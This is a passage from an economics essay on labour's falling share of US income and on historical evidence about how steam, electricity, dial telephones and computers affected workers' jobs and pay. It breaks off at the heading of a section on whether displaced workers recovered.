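The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has measured labour's share of business output outside farming in a series that begins in 1947. The share was about 65 per cent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. It averaged 62.4 per cent in the 1980s and 61.7 per cent in the 1990s (S&P Global, 2026), and was 63.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It has averaged 55.5 per cent since the start of 2020 (S&P Global, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 per cent, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest figure in the series, apart from the 52.8 per cent that the bureau published for the previous quarter before its annual revision of the data.

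Labour's share held up through the 1980s and 1990s, while firms were buying huge numbers of computers, and it was above the decade's average at the height of the productivity surge. Nearly all of the fall came afterwards.

A second measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which is all the income earned in the country. This share fell from 58 per cent in 1980 to 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while corporate profits rose from 6 per cent to nearly 12 (Fortune, 2026). A year later workers' share was 49.6 per cent, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Profits took a record share in the same quarter (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*,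 2026).

#### Housing and depreciation

In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, the think tank ITIF calls the alarm misplaced and points out that domestic income includes the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves. Between early 2015 and early 2026 wages and salaries rose by 68 per cent and rental income by 92 per cent. ITIF attributes the faster growth in rental income to a housing shortage. Matthew Rognlie argued in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) that housing accounted for the long-run rise in capital's share across the large rich economies.

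That argument applies to the second measure but not the first, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves owner-occupied housing out of business output and still finds a record-low labour share. The weakness of the Bureau's measure is its treatment of the self-employed. The Bureau cannot observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work, so it assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. In research that refines this assumption, the fall is only moderately smaller.

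Faster depreciation could lower labour's share of gross output without lowering its share of net output, which is what remains after replacing old equipment. If a firm produces output worth 100, pays 60 in wages and spends 10 on replacement, labour gets 60 per cent of gross output and 67 per cent of net output. If the firm then switches to software that becomes obsolete faster, spends 15 on replacement and pays 57 in wages for the same output, the gross share falls to 57 per cent but the net share is still 67. The economist Benjamin Bridgman thinks something like this explains part of the American decline. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, however, found in worldwide data that gross and net shares followed much the same broad trends.

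#### Cheaper capital and automation

Karabarbounis and Neiman's explanation is that equipment became so cheap that firms used it in place of people. Whether this lowers labour's share depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the cost of using machines halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2, firms buy so many more machines that their spending on them doubles relative to the wage bill, and labour's share falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms buy only a few more, so their spending on machines falls by about 30 per cent relative to the wage bill and labour's share rises.

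Cheaper capital therefore lowers labour's share only if the elasticity is above 1, and several estimates are below 1. Autor and Kausik estimate it at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries, although these figures have the same problem with the choice of units as their wage estimates.

The automation explanation avoids this obstacle because automation always lowers labour's share in the task model, but the timing is harder to explain. Firms had automated much clerical and factory work before 2000, yet the share hardly moved. For the explanation to hold, new tasks for people must have offset the loss for decades and then stopped doing so. That may be true, but the national labour share cannot confirm it because it reflects only the net effect.

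#### Dominant firms and shooting stars

Other explanations focus on the growth of the most profitable firms. These firms pay out less of their revenue in wages, so when they take over a market, labour's share falls even if no firm changes its behaviour. David Autor and several co-authors showed in 2020 that labour shares fell as concentration rose. Simcha Barkai found that the share going to capital, counted as the cost of using it, had also fallen, which means the share going to pure profit had risen. Others object that the apparent rise in firms' mark-ups (prices relative to costs) largely disappears when firms are weighted properly.

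Using the census of American factories, Kehrig and Vincent (2020) found in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* that labour's share of value added in manufacturing fell from 61 per cent in 1967 to 41 per cent in 2012. Over the same years the share in the typical plant rose by about 3 percentage points.

Wages and the typical plant's labour share can both rise while labour's overall share falls. For example, three imaginary plants might each add value worth 100 and pay 61 in wages. Later, two of them still add 100 but pay 64, while the third adds 300 and pays 77. Wages have risen at all three plants, and labour's share in the typical plant has risen from 61 to 64 per cent. Across all three, labour now gets 205 out of 500, so its share has fallen from 61 to 41 per cent.

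Kehrig and Vincent followed individual plants and found that the fall came from plants whose labour share dropped as they grew. It did not come from plants opening and closing, or from the growth of plants that had always had low labour shares. The plants behind the fall paid ordinary wages but earned far more per worker, and they charged higher prices than their rivals. A better production technique should lower prices, and employers with power over their staff should pay less, so Kehrig and Vincent conclude that demand was the main cause, through popular new products or strong brands. The low-share plants also advertised more.

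The advantage did not last. A plant in the lowest fifth by labour share had nearly a 60 per cent chance of leaving that group within five years, and its labour share usually recovered within five to eight. The study calls these plants "shooting stars" rather than superstars. Its evidence covers only manufacturing and ends in 2012, while much of the later decline in the national labour share happened when services already made up most of the economy.

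Computers could still be behind these changes, if cheap computing is what allows a firm to triple its sales without tripling its staff. Some of the research that Kehrig and Vincent review suggests this, and the timing fits. The timing also fits the Economic Policy Institute's explanation, which attributes the break of the 1970s "near-entirely" to policy: weaker unions, a lower minimum wage and a tolerance of unemployment. Unions shrank, trade grew and computers spread in the same decades, so a national series can date a change to 1973 or to 2000 but can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether a fall in the labour share from 61 to 41 per cent came from every factory cutting its workers' share by a third.

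## Workers in places that adopted steam and electricity

Several local studies of steam and electricity find that adopters paid better than non-adopters. Their findings differ on which workers gained and on whether adopters added or cut jobs.

### Separating cause from selection

Suppose mills that install steam engines raise pay by 10 per cent over twenty years, while mills without engines raise it by 4 per cent. Steam may not have caused the difference, because an ambitious owner in a growing town might have paid well to attract workers even without an engine. Economists call this problem selection, meaning that the firms that choose a technology differ from the rest before they adopt it. In France, the industries that later adopted steam already had more workers and paid them more, according to the working paper *The impact of mechanisation on wages and employment*.

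One remedy is to compare how pay changed at each mill. If steam mills always paid 2 francs more than other mills, even before they had engines, that gap does not affect the comparison. The method does not help if owners bought engines just when they were about to expand anyway.

A better remedy is to use something that made adoption cheaper but did not affect wages in any other way. Coal was expensive to move overland before the railways, so steam power cost less near a coalfield. In a hypothetical example, 60 per cent of mills near coal adopt steam, compared with 20 per cent of mills far from it, and pay rises by 4 percentage points more near coal. If coal affects pay only through steam, the 4 points must come from the extra 40 per cent of mills that have engines, so steam raises pay in those mills by 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 per cent. Economists call distance from coal an instrument for steam. For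 electricity they use distance from hydroelectric stations, because early stations could not send power far at a reasonable cost.

The calculation fails if coal affected pay other than through steam. If coal mines competed for workers and added 2 points to pay nearby, the remaining 2 points would put steam's true effect at 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 per cent, half the estimate.

### Steam in France

Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf (2023), in *The Effect of Mechanisation on Labour*, applied this method to the first two French industrial censuses, from the 1840s and the 1860s. They compared local industries, such as flour milling in one district with flour milling in another, and found 2,614 of them in both censuses. About 18 per cent used steam in the 1840s and about 36 per cent in the 1860s. The two instruments were distance from the nearest coal deposit and distance from Fresnes-sur-Escaut in the far north,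 where France's first commercial steam engine began pumping water from a mine in 1732. Knowledge of the engines spread from there.

Employment grew by 122 per cent more in the local industries that adopted steam between the censuses than in those that did not. Pay grew by 20 per cent more for men, 31 per cent more for women and 24 per cent more for children, and revenue grew by 147 per cent more. Labour's share of revenue hardly changed, because payrolls and revenue grew by similar amounts. In industries that already had steam in the 1840s, employment grew by 123 per cent more and men's pay by 17 per cent more over the next twenty years, so the gains continued after the first years of adoption.

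Two letters from 1835 show how an engine could create jobs. The owner of an iron foundry near Besançon wanted to take more water from the river Doubs so that the works could run all year. The chief engineer of the river refused because the water would have become too shallow for boats. The owner instead bought two steam engines, which cost more but made up for the missing water, and hired eight more blacksmiths, a foreman and a mechanic.

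The foundry also shows a problem with the wage figures. A foreman and a mechanic earn more than a labourer, so hiring them raises average pay even if nobody already at the works gets a rise. Some of the 20 per cent may come from such hiring, because the censuses record average wages in each trade rather than what individuals earned. Hiring foremen and mechanics is unlikely to explain the larger gains of women and children, few of whom can have held those jobs.

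The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Simple comparisons without the instruments usually give smaller effects. Those comparisons may be too low, or the estimates using the instruments may be too high because being near coal, or in the industrial north, helped employers in other ways. Ridolfi and colleagues found no link between their instruments and banking, education or town growth before steam, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out. In wool milling, the estimated gains were larger, at 203 per cent for employment and 38 per cent for men's pay, but they rest on only 140 observations and a weaker instrument.

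Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf later used a different method in *Labour-Friendly Steam Power* (2026), comparing trades by how well steam suited them and how strongly local energy costs encouraged owners to replace water power with it. They again found that steam went with more jobs and higher wages. In the earliest version of their work, they compared changes over time without instrumental variables and found the same, so the direction of the result does not depend on one method.

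The French figures measure labour's share as wages divided by revenue, which includes the cost of raw materials. A steady share therefore does not show that owners and workers divided the gains in the old proportions. Suppose a mill sells cloth for 100, spends 60 on wool and pays 20 in wages. Its workers get 20 per cent of revenue and half of the 40 that the mill adds to the value of the wool. If the mill later sells cloth for 250, spends 125 on wool and pays 50 in wages, its workers still get 20 per cent of revenue, but only 40 per cent of the value added.

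### Electricity and jobs

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, studied 142 industries in 134 urban areas of the United States between 1890 and 1940. Places near hydroelectric stations also benefit from their rivers in other ways, such as cheap transport, so they compared industries within each place. Paper and flour mills used a great deal of power, while makers of fur goods and artificial flowers used little. If cheap electricity raised productivity, the industries that used more power should have pulled ahead of the others by more in places near a station than elsewhere.

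Nearby power stations soon raised output per worker more in industries that used more power. The estimates compare an industry that used more power in 1890 than three-quarters of the others with one that used more than only a quarter of them. By 1900, having a station within 70 kilometres had raised output per worker in the first industry by 4 per cent relative to the second. The advantage grew to about 11 per cent by 1920 and lasted until 1940. There was no such advantage in 1880, before factories had electricity, or beyond about 70 kilometres, where the price advantage also ended.

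When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries that used a lot of power with others across the country, they saw no gain until 1930. They conclude that the cost of getting electricity held most factories back more than the difficulty of reorganising around it did. That would explain part of the delay before electricity raised productivity.

Electricity's effect on jobs depended on the size of firms. In places and industries where the average firm was small in 1890, output and employment grew strongly and output per worker rose little before 1930. Where the average firm was large, output per worker rose early, but employment fell at first and showed no consistent growth afterwards. Fiszbein and colleagues explain this by competition. A small firm with many rivals has to pass the savings from cheaper power on to its customers, who buy more, so it needs more workers. A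 large firm with few rivals can keep its prices up, sell about the same amount and keep the savings as profit. They lacked the price and output data to show this directly, so they used firm size as a proxy for market power.

Wages fell as a share of value added in industries that used a lot of power and were near hydropower, although the estimates are imprecise. The estimated effect is negative in every census year from 1900 to 1930 but clearly different from zero in only one (1910 in the paper's results table, 1920 in its text). The mix of workers also changed, with fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that electricity created more jobs than it destroyed, but that the new jobs paid less on balance.

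Electricity reduced employment at concrete plants during the Great Depression. Morin, in *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption*, followed 630 plants, which averaged 13 workers each, between 1929 and 1935. Morin's instrument is the share of a state's electricity that came from coal in 1927. Hydroelectric stations already captured about 90 per cent of the energy in falling water, so they had little room to improve. Coal stations captured only about a quarter of the energy in coal and were improving fast, so electricity prices fell more in states that relied on them. Concrete suits the method because it is heavy and must reach the customer within hours of mixing, so plants locate near building sites rather than near cheap power.

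Where electricity became cheaper, plants installed more motors per worker and produced more concrete per worker. The price of concrete fell, but plants sold no more of it, so they employed fewer people and labour's share of revenue dropped. Morin attributes about 15 per cent of the fall in employment at these plants to cheaper electricity. The effects were much stronger in counties where the Depression was deep. In the other counties, only the number of motors per worker changed clearly, so Morin treats the average effects as an upper bound on electricity's effects in normal times.

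Coal states and hydroelectric states may also have fared differently in the Depression for other reasons, such as dam-building, which uses a lot of concrete. Leaving out plants within 50 miles of a dam under construction gave a similar estimate for jobs but weakened the instrument.

Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that Morin found job losses because the cement industry was among the most concentrated in the country, but Morin studied concrete, which the census counts as a separate industry. Fewer than 5 per cent of concrete plants were in a state with fewer than five competitors, though this figure may overstate the competition, since a plant competes only with others close enough to supply the same building site. Still, concrete prices fell and profits showed no clear change, which suggests that firms did not keep the savings. A simpler explanation for the job losses is that few people were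 building in the early 1930s, so lower prices did not attract more buyers.

### Electricity and pay

In *Gains from factory electrification*, the economist Will Damron follows 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, using the state labour department's yearly reports on individual factories. As mills switched from steam, the share using electricity rose from about 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10 per cent relative to mills that had not, and their workforces stayed about the same size.

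The best-paid men in these mills gained about 4.5 per cent in daily pay and the best-paid women about 3 per cent. The lowest-paid men and women had no measurable gain. The top wage rose for women as well as men, which would not be explained just by mills hiring electricians. Damron thinks electricity reduced the need for unskilled workers who carried materials around the mill, because owners could arrange the machines in the order they were used.

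For industries other than textiles, furniture and tobacco, the reports give each factory's total wage bill. They also show how much of a pay gap can come from selection. I have converted Damron's estimates into percentages in the table below.

| Electrified factories compared with others, 1915–26 | Average pay | Output per worker | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same industry and year | 48% higher | 72% higher | 3.7 points lower |
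| Also allowing for size, capital, horsepower and share of women | 30% higher | 48% higher | 2.5 points lower |
| The same factories followed from 1915 to 1920 | 17% higher | 25% higher | 1.7 points lower, which could be chance |

About two-thirds of the pay gap disappears when the comparison follows the same factories over time, so much of the apparent effect of electricity probably existed before the motors were installed. Damron suggests that some of the shrinkage occurs because old factories could not reorganise as fully as new ones, so following them misses part of the benefit. Both explanations may be true. The article's text gives an average pay gap of 16 per cent, which matches only the last row. Damron could not find a good enough instrument, so these estimates are weaker evidence of cause than those that use hydropower or coal.

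Output per worker rises by more than pay in every row. Workers at electrified factories earned more, but their pay did not rise in proportion to their output.

Swedish evidence points to a more equal division. The state built two large hydroelectric stations, Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, and planned from the start to join them with a power line, which it finished in 1921. Parishes between the two stations got electricity because they were on the route, whether or not they had industry. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021), in *More Power to the People*, used the line to study strikes in 2,470 parishes. Strikes became more common after electricity arrived, but most were for higher pay or shorter hours, not against dismissals or pay cuts. Strikes were most frequent in industries where employers wanted more workers. Electricity seems to have improved these workers' bargaining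 position, since a strike is more likely to succeed when the employer needs the strikers.

Most of the new jobs went to people with low or medium skills. In *Power for progress*, Jayes, Molinder and Enflo (2025) found the same pattern in incomes. People in parishes with electricity earned more than people elsewhere, and the gains were largest for low earners and people with only primary schooling, so inequality fell. The income data came from the 1930 census, according to *Like moths to a flame* (Jayes, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work.

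The income gains appeared in parishes with strong unions and in parishes with weak ones. An earlier working-paper version of *Power for progress* took this as a sign that electricity was "an innately labor-supporting technology", which I think goes too far. Even Swedish parishes with few union members were in a country where unions were strong for the time, and employers there may have raised pay partly to keep unions out. The comparison between parishes therefore cannot show what would have happened in a country with weak unions or laws hostile to them. The American results also count against the idea that electricity favours workers by its nature, and Jayes concludes in the thesis that a technology's effects also depend on laws, unions and politics.

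### Why the results disagree

| | Jobs | Pay | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, French local industries (Ridolfi and colleagues) | Up strongly | Up for men, women and children | No clear change, measured against revenue |
| Electricity, US urban industries (Fiszbein and colleagues) | Up where firms were small | Not estimated; more low-paid jobs | Down, but imprecise |
| Electricity, North Carolina cotton mills (*Gains from factory electrification*) | No clear change | Up for the best paid only | Not recorded |
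| Electricity, Swedish parishes (Molinder and colleagues; Jayes and colleagues) | Up, mostly low- and medium-skilled | Up, most for low earners | Not estimated |
| Electricity, US concrete plants (Morin) | Down | Not estimated | Down |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the machines did. In the task model, machines that do more of the work already mechanised raise the demand for workers, while machines that take over tasks from workers may lower it. The engines at the Besançon foundry did the same job as the river. In the concrete industry, a 1929 advertisement promised that an electric-age mixer would let one man do the job of six.

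Jobs also depend on demand, because cheaper production creates them only if customers buy enough more of the product. French steam users more than doubled their sales relative to other firms, and American industries with many small firms also expanded. Concrete plants could not expand during the Depression, no matter how cheap their product became.

The studies also count different people. Damron studied pay within factories, where electricity raised the top wages but not the bottom ones. Jayes and colleagues studied everyone in a parish, including farm workers, who earned less than almost anyone in a factory. In a hypothetical parish of ten workers, six are farmhands earning 2 crowns a day, two are unskilled mill hands earning 4, and two are skilled mill hands earning 6. When electricity arrives, the skilled workers' pay rises to 6.50, and the mill hires three of the farmhands at 4 crowns.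 Pay within the mill becomes less equal, but the poorest six workers' share of all earnings in the parish rises from 38 to 46 per cent. A factory study and a parish study would therefore correctly report opposite results.

Gaggl and three co-authors estimate that between 1910 and 1940 electrification raised the share of operatives (workers who run machines) in the average US county by 3.5 percentage points and lowered the share of farmers by 2.9 points, mostly through rural electrification. Where many people still worked on farms, the main benefit for low earners may have been a way out of farm work.

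### How adopters can pay more while national wages stand still

A local study compares adopters with non-adopters, so it cannot detect a change that affects both equally. The French calculation explains pay in a local industry by that industry's usual level of pay, a national change between the two censuses, and the effect of having steam. If steam engines lowered everyone's pay by 5 per cent, for example by making skilled workers easier to replace across the country, the calculation would count the loss as part of the national change, and the estimated effect of steam would stay the same.

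Adopters can also grow by taking business from others. In the grain economy, for example, farms with the new plough could pay 40 per cent more than their neighbours while the national average did not change. Jobs can shift in the same way. If two towns have 100 weavers each and the one that adopts steam draws 20 from the other, a local study comparing the two would find 50 per cent more weavers in the town with steam, although the total is still 200.

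Local studies can also miss gains that spread across the whole country. If workers could move freely, employers everywhere would have to pay the same for the same work. A study would then find no pay gap between adopters and others, even if steam had raised every wage in the country. The pay gap in the French data therefore suggests that many workers could not or did not want to move to the steam districts, or that steam users hired more skilled people.

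None of these studies estimates how much adopters took from others, but this problem affects some of them more than others. A parish study includes losses at other firms in the same parish, which a factory study leaves out, so the Swedish gains are harder to explain away than those of a single factory. They could still have come at the expense of parishes without electricity. In concrete, business-stealing cannot account for the difference between coal states and hydroelectric states, because a plant in New Jersey could not take customers from one in California. The concrete estimate, which found job losses, is therefore the least affected by this problem, although it covers only one small industry in a depression. It also leaves out any jobs that cheaper electricity created elsewhere in the economy.

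Local and national figures can also differ because of the cost of living. Workers at two employers in the same year pay roughly the same price for bread, so a rise in that price does not change how their wages compare. During the French wars, when living costs cancelled nearly all of British workers' gains, a local study could have found steam mills paying more while most workers could buy no more than before.

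This limits what the French results can show about Engels' pause. Ridolfi and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the common view that early industrialisation set workers back. The findings are good evidence that French employers who bought steam engines did not generally do so to employ fewer people at lower pay. But they cover the 1840s to the 1860s, when real wages were also rising in Britain. They also compare French industries with one another, so they cannot show whether pay in France as a whole kept up with output.

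The gap between local and national figures is reversed for labour's share in the United States. Wages fell as a share of value added in the industries that gained most from early electricity, relative to other industries, while labour's share was rising nationally. This relative fall could mean that labour's share rose everywhere but rose less where power was cheap, or that it fell in electrified industries while rising elsewhere.

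Finally, a comparison over time can include only places recorded at both the start and the end. The French census of the 1840s recorded 3,839 local industries, and only 2,614 of them also appear in the census of the 1860s. Some of the other 1,225 may have dropped out because officials changed how they grouped or recorded trades. Others may have closed because steam-powered rivals elsewhere undercut them, and their workers would then be among those whom steam hurt most. The wage and employment figures for steam leave out these workers, and the censuses do not show where they went.

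## Workers whose jobs were mechanised

Wage series and factory censuses don't show what happened to workers after machines replaced them. Historians know something about four such groups: English handloom weavers, farm labourers who threshed grain by hand, American telephone operators, and the clerks and factory workers whose tasks were taken over by computers. The telephone operators are the only group in which economists have traced large numbers of individuals for ten years afterwards.

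### Handloom weavers

In the early eighteenth century, it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. Samuel Crompton's mule, a spinning machine of about 1780, cut this to 2,000 hours, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Weavers still worked by hand, so turning the extra yarn into cloth took more of their time, and merchants competing for weavers bid up their pay. By some accounts, a weaver in the 1780s and 1790s could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

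The trade was easy to learn and people could do it at home, so the high pay drew in thousands of newcomers. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce the figures that the statistician George Wood published in 1910. A shilling was 12 old pence (d).

| | Hand weavers | Their weekly pay | Cotton factory workers | Their weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | 90,000 | 121d |
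| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 126,000 | 124d |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 75d (in 1830) | 187,000 | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 331,000 | – |

Much of the collapse in hand weavers' pay came too early to have been caused by the power loom, which usually gets the blame. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, and the first ones worked hardly faster than a handloom. Between 1806 and 1815, the average pay of all cotton workers fell from 200d to 150d while factory pay stayed at about 120d, which implies that hand weavers' pay had fallen to about 165d by 1815. The number of hand weavers was still growing, so overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall. Merchants paid by the piece, and weavers responded to lower rates by working longer, which put still more cloth on the market.

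Power looms can better explain why handloom weavers' pay never recovered and why their jobs then disappeared. By the mid-1820s a power loom could work up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and one boy minding two of them could do the work of fifteen hand weavers. The number of power looms rose from 14,150 in 1820 to at least 100,000 in 1833.

A weaving family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 25 in 1819 and 12 in 1833. After the costs of keeping and housing the looms, it had about 47 shillings left for food and clothing in 1814 and less than 8 in 1833. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income had bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820. Over the same two decades, the average British real wage in Crafts's figures rose by 2 per cent. The weavers were petitioning for help and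 had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them also described a steep decline.

By 1820 hand weavers earned a fifth less than factory workers, yet few took factory jobs. The historian David Landes thought they were unwilling to give up their independence for factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that this played a part, but stress the lack of other work. Cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, and the later jobs on power looms mostly went to women and children, who cost less.

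Between 1831 and 1850 the number of hand weavers fell by 200,000 and cotton factories added 144,000 jobs. Wood's figures do not show how many weavers got those jobs. If weavers worked for forty years, their ages were evenly spread, and nobody joined the trade after 1831, retirement alone would have left about 126,000 in 1850. Only 40,000 remained, so on these rough assumptions more than 80,000 left in mid-career or died early. Weavers who found mill work would have earned about half what a weaver earned in 1806.

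### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers threshed crops by beating them with a flail to separate the grain from its husks. They did this mostly in winter, when farms had little other work, and it could provide half of their winter income. A landowner near Canterbury said that in a parish without machines, at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May. Horse-driven threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-driven ones about ten times. Farmers bought more threshing machines after 1810, as they became cheaper and more reliable.

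In August 1830 labourers in Kent began the unrest known as the Captain Swing riots. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, asked whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines recorded in official farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots occurred in 26.1 per cent of those with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without.

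That comparison could overstate or understate the effect of machines on riots. For example, it would understate the effect if farmers avoided machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument, as the studies of steam used distance from coal. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and soil type influenced how much wheat a parish grew. Parishes with only heavy clay soil had, on average, 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with no such soil. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 6.4 extra riots per machine, compared with 0.39 from the simple comparison with similar controls.

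The larger figure is implausible if taken literally, since the average parish had only 0.31 riots. Missing records may explain much of its size. If newspapers and surveys recorded only one machine in ten, each actual machine would have caused about 0.6 riots. Soil may also have affected unrest other than through machines, for instance if wheat districts relied more on hired labourers. The study is good evidence that machines caused riots, but not of how many riots each machine caused.

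Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6 per cent where threshing machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. Both figures are below the 12.8 per cent average for winter in their table, so they probably measure the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. Summer unemployment was no higher in parishes with machines, as one would expect if labourers had lost winter threshing work.

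Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, which Caprettini and Voth interpret as a sign that labourers there could leave for other work instead of rioting. Machines led to more unrest where landowners had enclosed the common land, because families there had lost another source of support.

Nobody has traced what the threshers earned in later life. An earlier version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas that had rioted. If so, the rioters delayed mechanisation for others, though they suffered terribly for it themselves. The finding deserves only modest weight because the published article's abstract omits it.

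### Telephone operators

In 1920 about 2 per cent of working American women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. That is close to the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff. Mechanical switching let callers dial for themselves. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, introduced it one city at a time.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares towns and cities that changed to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, changed in March 1939, so Lowell gives some idea of what would have happened in Lawrence without dialling. The sample has about 2,850 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had changed by 1940.

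#### Women already in the job

Historians can usually follow only men from one census to the next, because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross got round this by using family trees from FamilySearch, a genealogy website whose users link census records to their own ancestors. They traced about 27,000 telephone operators over ten years and compared most of them with working women of a similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhood.

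Telephone operators in cities that mechanised their exchanges were 8 percentage points less likely than similar operators elsewhere to still be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards in hotels and offices. Women over 25 suffered most, and were about 7 points less likely to have any paid work. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

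Among operators who kept working, mechanisation pushed about one in ten into a lower-paying occupation. Across the whole group, the typical pay of their occupations was 5 to 6 per cent lower as a result. These figures use the average pay of women in each occupation, because the census did not record individual pay until 1940. The operators' own losses were larger if they started at the bottom of their new trades. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 51 had work a year later, but many had been unemployed in between and now earned less, which suggests that losses were larger.

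#### Women who would have entered it

When a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, employers immediately began hiring far fewer new operators, and the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. But young white American-born women, almost the only people AT&T hired for this work, were just as likely to have a job as before.

Growth in other occupations made up for the lost telephone operator jobs. Among young working women, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 and the share who were typists or secretaries rose by 0.5. Women aged 21 to 25 mostly found jobs that paid about as well. Those aged 16 to 20 more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 per cent.

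The employment figures alone are weak evidence that other work replaced the lost telephone operator jobs. The estimated change in the employment rate is 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 either way, and the lost jobs amounted to only 0.7 points, so the test could barely distinguish full replacement from none. The matching rise in other occupations makes replacement more convincing. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no fall in young women's wages, though their data could not rule out changes of up to 10 per cent.

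Telephone companies usually raised their charges after switching to dialling, so cheaper service cannot explain the new jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the young women the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might have hired a medical stenographer, a job title that first appeared in this period, to take notes. This is some of the best direct evidence for new tasks, although it does not show that dialling caused employers to invent them.

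The replacement jobs did not appear everywhere. In the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after the change to dialling. Cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also adjusted less well.

### Computers and routine work

Computers took over parts of many jobs instead of one whole occupation, so the change can't be dated the way the closing of a city's switchboard can. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out the standard account in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), arguing that a computer can do a task when programmers can write down the rules for it. Such tasks include adding up accounts and repeating the same movement on an assembly line. Programmers could not at the time write down the rules for diagnosing an illness or managing a team, and workers who did such things became more productive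 because computers gave them cheaper information.

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) used American data on the tasks people did at work between 1960 and 1998. It found that industries that computerised faster also moved away from routine tasks faster, even among people with the same education or in the same occupation. In the paper's model, this shift accounts for 60 per cent of the growth in demand for college graduates, relative to other workers, between 1970 and 1998.

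Many routine jobs were in offices and factories and paid middling wages. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* cites Autor's view that the loss of these jobs shrank the middle class and forced many people into less skilled, worse-paid work.

#### How much of the change in pay came from automation

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and birthplace, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over. The estimate combines how much of the group's pay came from each industry, how concentrated the group was in that industry's routine jobs, and how far automation had lowered the share of the industry's income that went to workers.

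Suppose two groups each earn half their pay in car factories, where automation has cut labour's share by 20 per cent. People in the first group are twice as likely as the average car worker to do routine work, so the group's displacement is 0.5 × 2 × 20, or 20 per cent. People in the second are half as likely, so its displacement is 0.5 × 0.5 × 20, or 5 per cent. If the first group's pay grows by 15 percentage points less than the second's, each extra point of displacement goes with one point less pay growth.

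Acemoglu and Restrepo made this comparison across all 500 groups and found that displacement accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the differences in how fast the groups' pay grew in the United States between 1980 and 2016.

An industry's labour share can fall for reasons other than automation. In Kehrig and Vincent's study of American factories, it fell mostly because some plants sold popular products at high prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also used only the part of the fall associated with robots, specialised machinery and software. They allowed for market power and the decline of unions too, and the link between displacement and slower pay growth remained. These checks strengthen their case but don't settle it, because manufacturing lost union members, faced more imports and bought robots in the same decades.

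Like the local studies of steam, the regression shows only relative losses, so Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a model of the whole economy to find out whether automation lowered anyone's real pay. In that model, automation widened pay gaps a great deal but raised productivity only modestly, so there was little extra output to offset the losses.

The groups also contain different people at the start and the end. A man who was 30 in 1980 and had left school early belonged to an older group by 2016, if he was still working. Far fewer Americans leave school early now, so those who do may be more disadvantaged than early leavers were in 1980. The average pay of early leavers could therefore fall without anyone taking a pay cut. Feigenbaum and Gross make the related point that, in this study, it is hard to separate the effects on existing workers from those on people who started work later. The estimate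 explains a large part of why some Americans' pay fell behind, but it does not show whether a particular clerk or machinist recovered.

### Whether the displaced recovered

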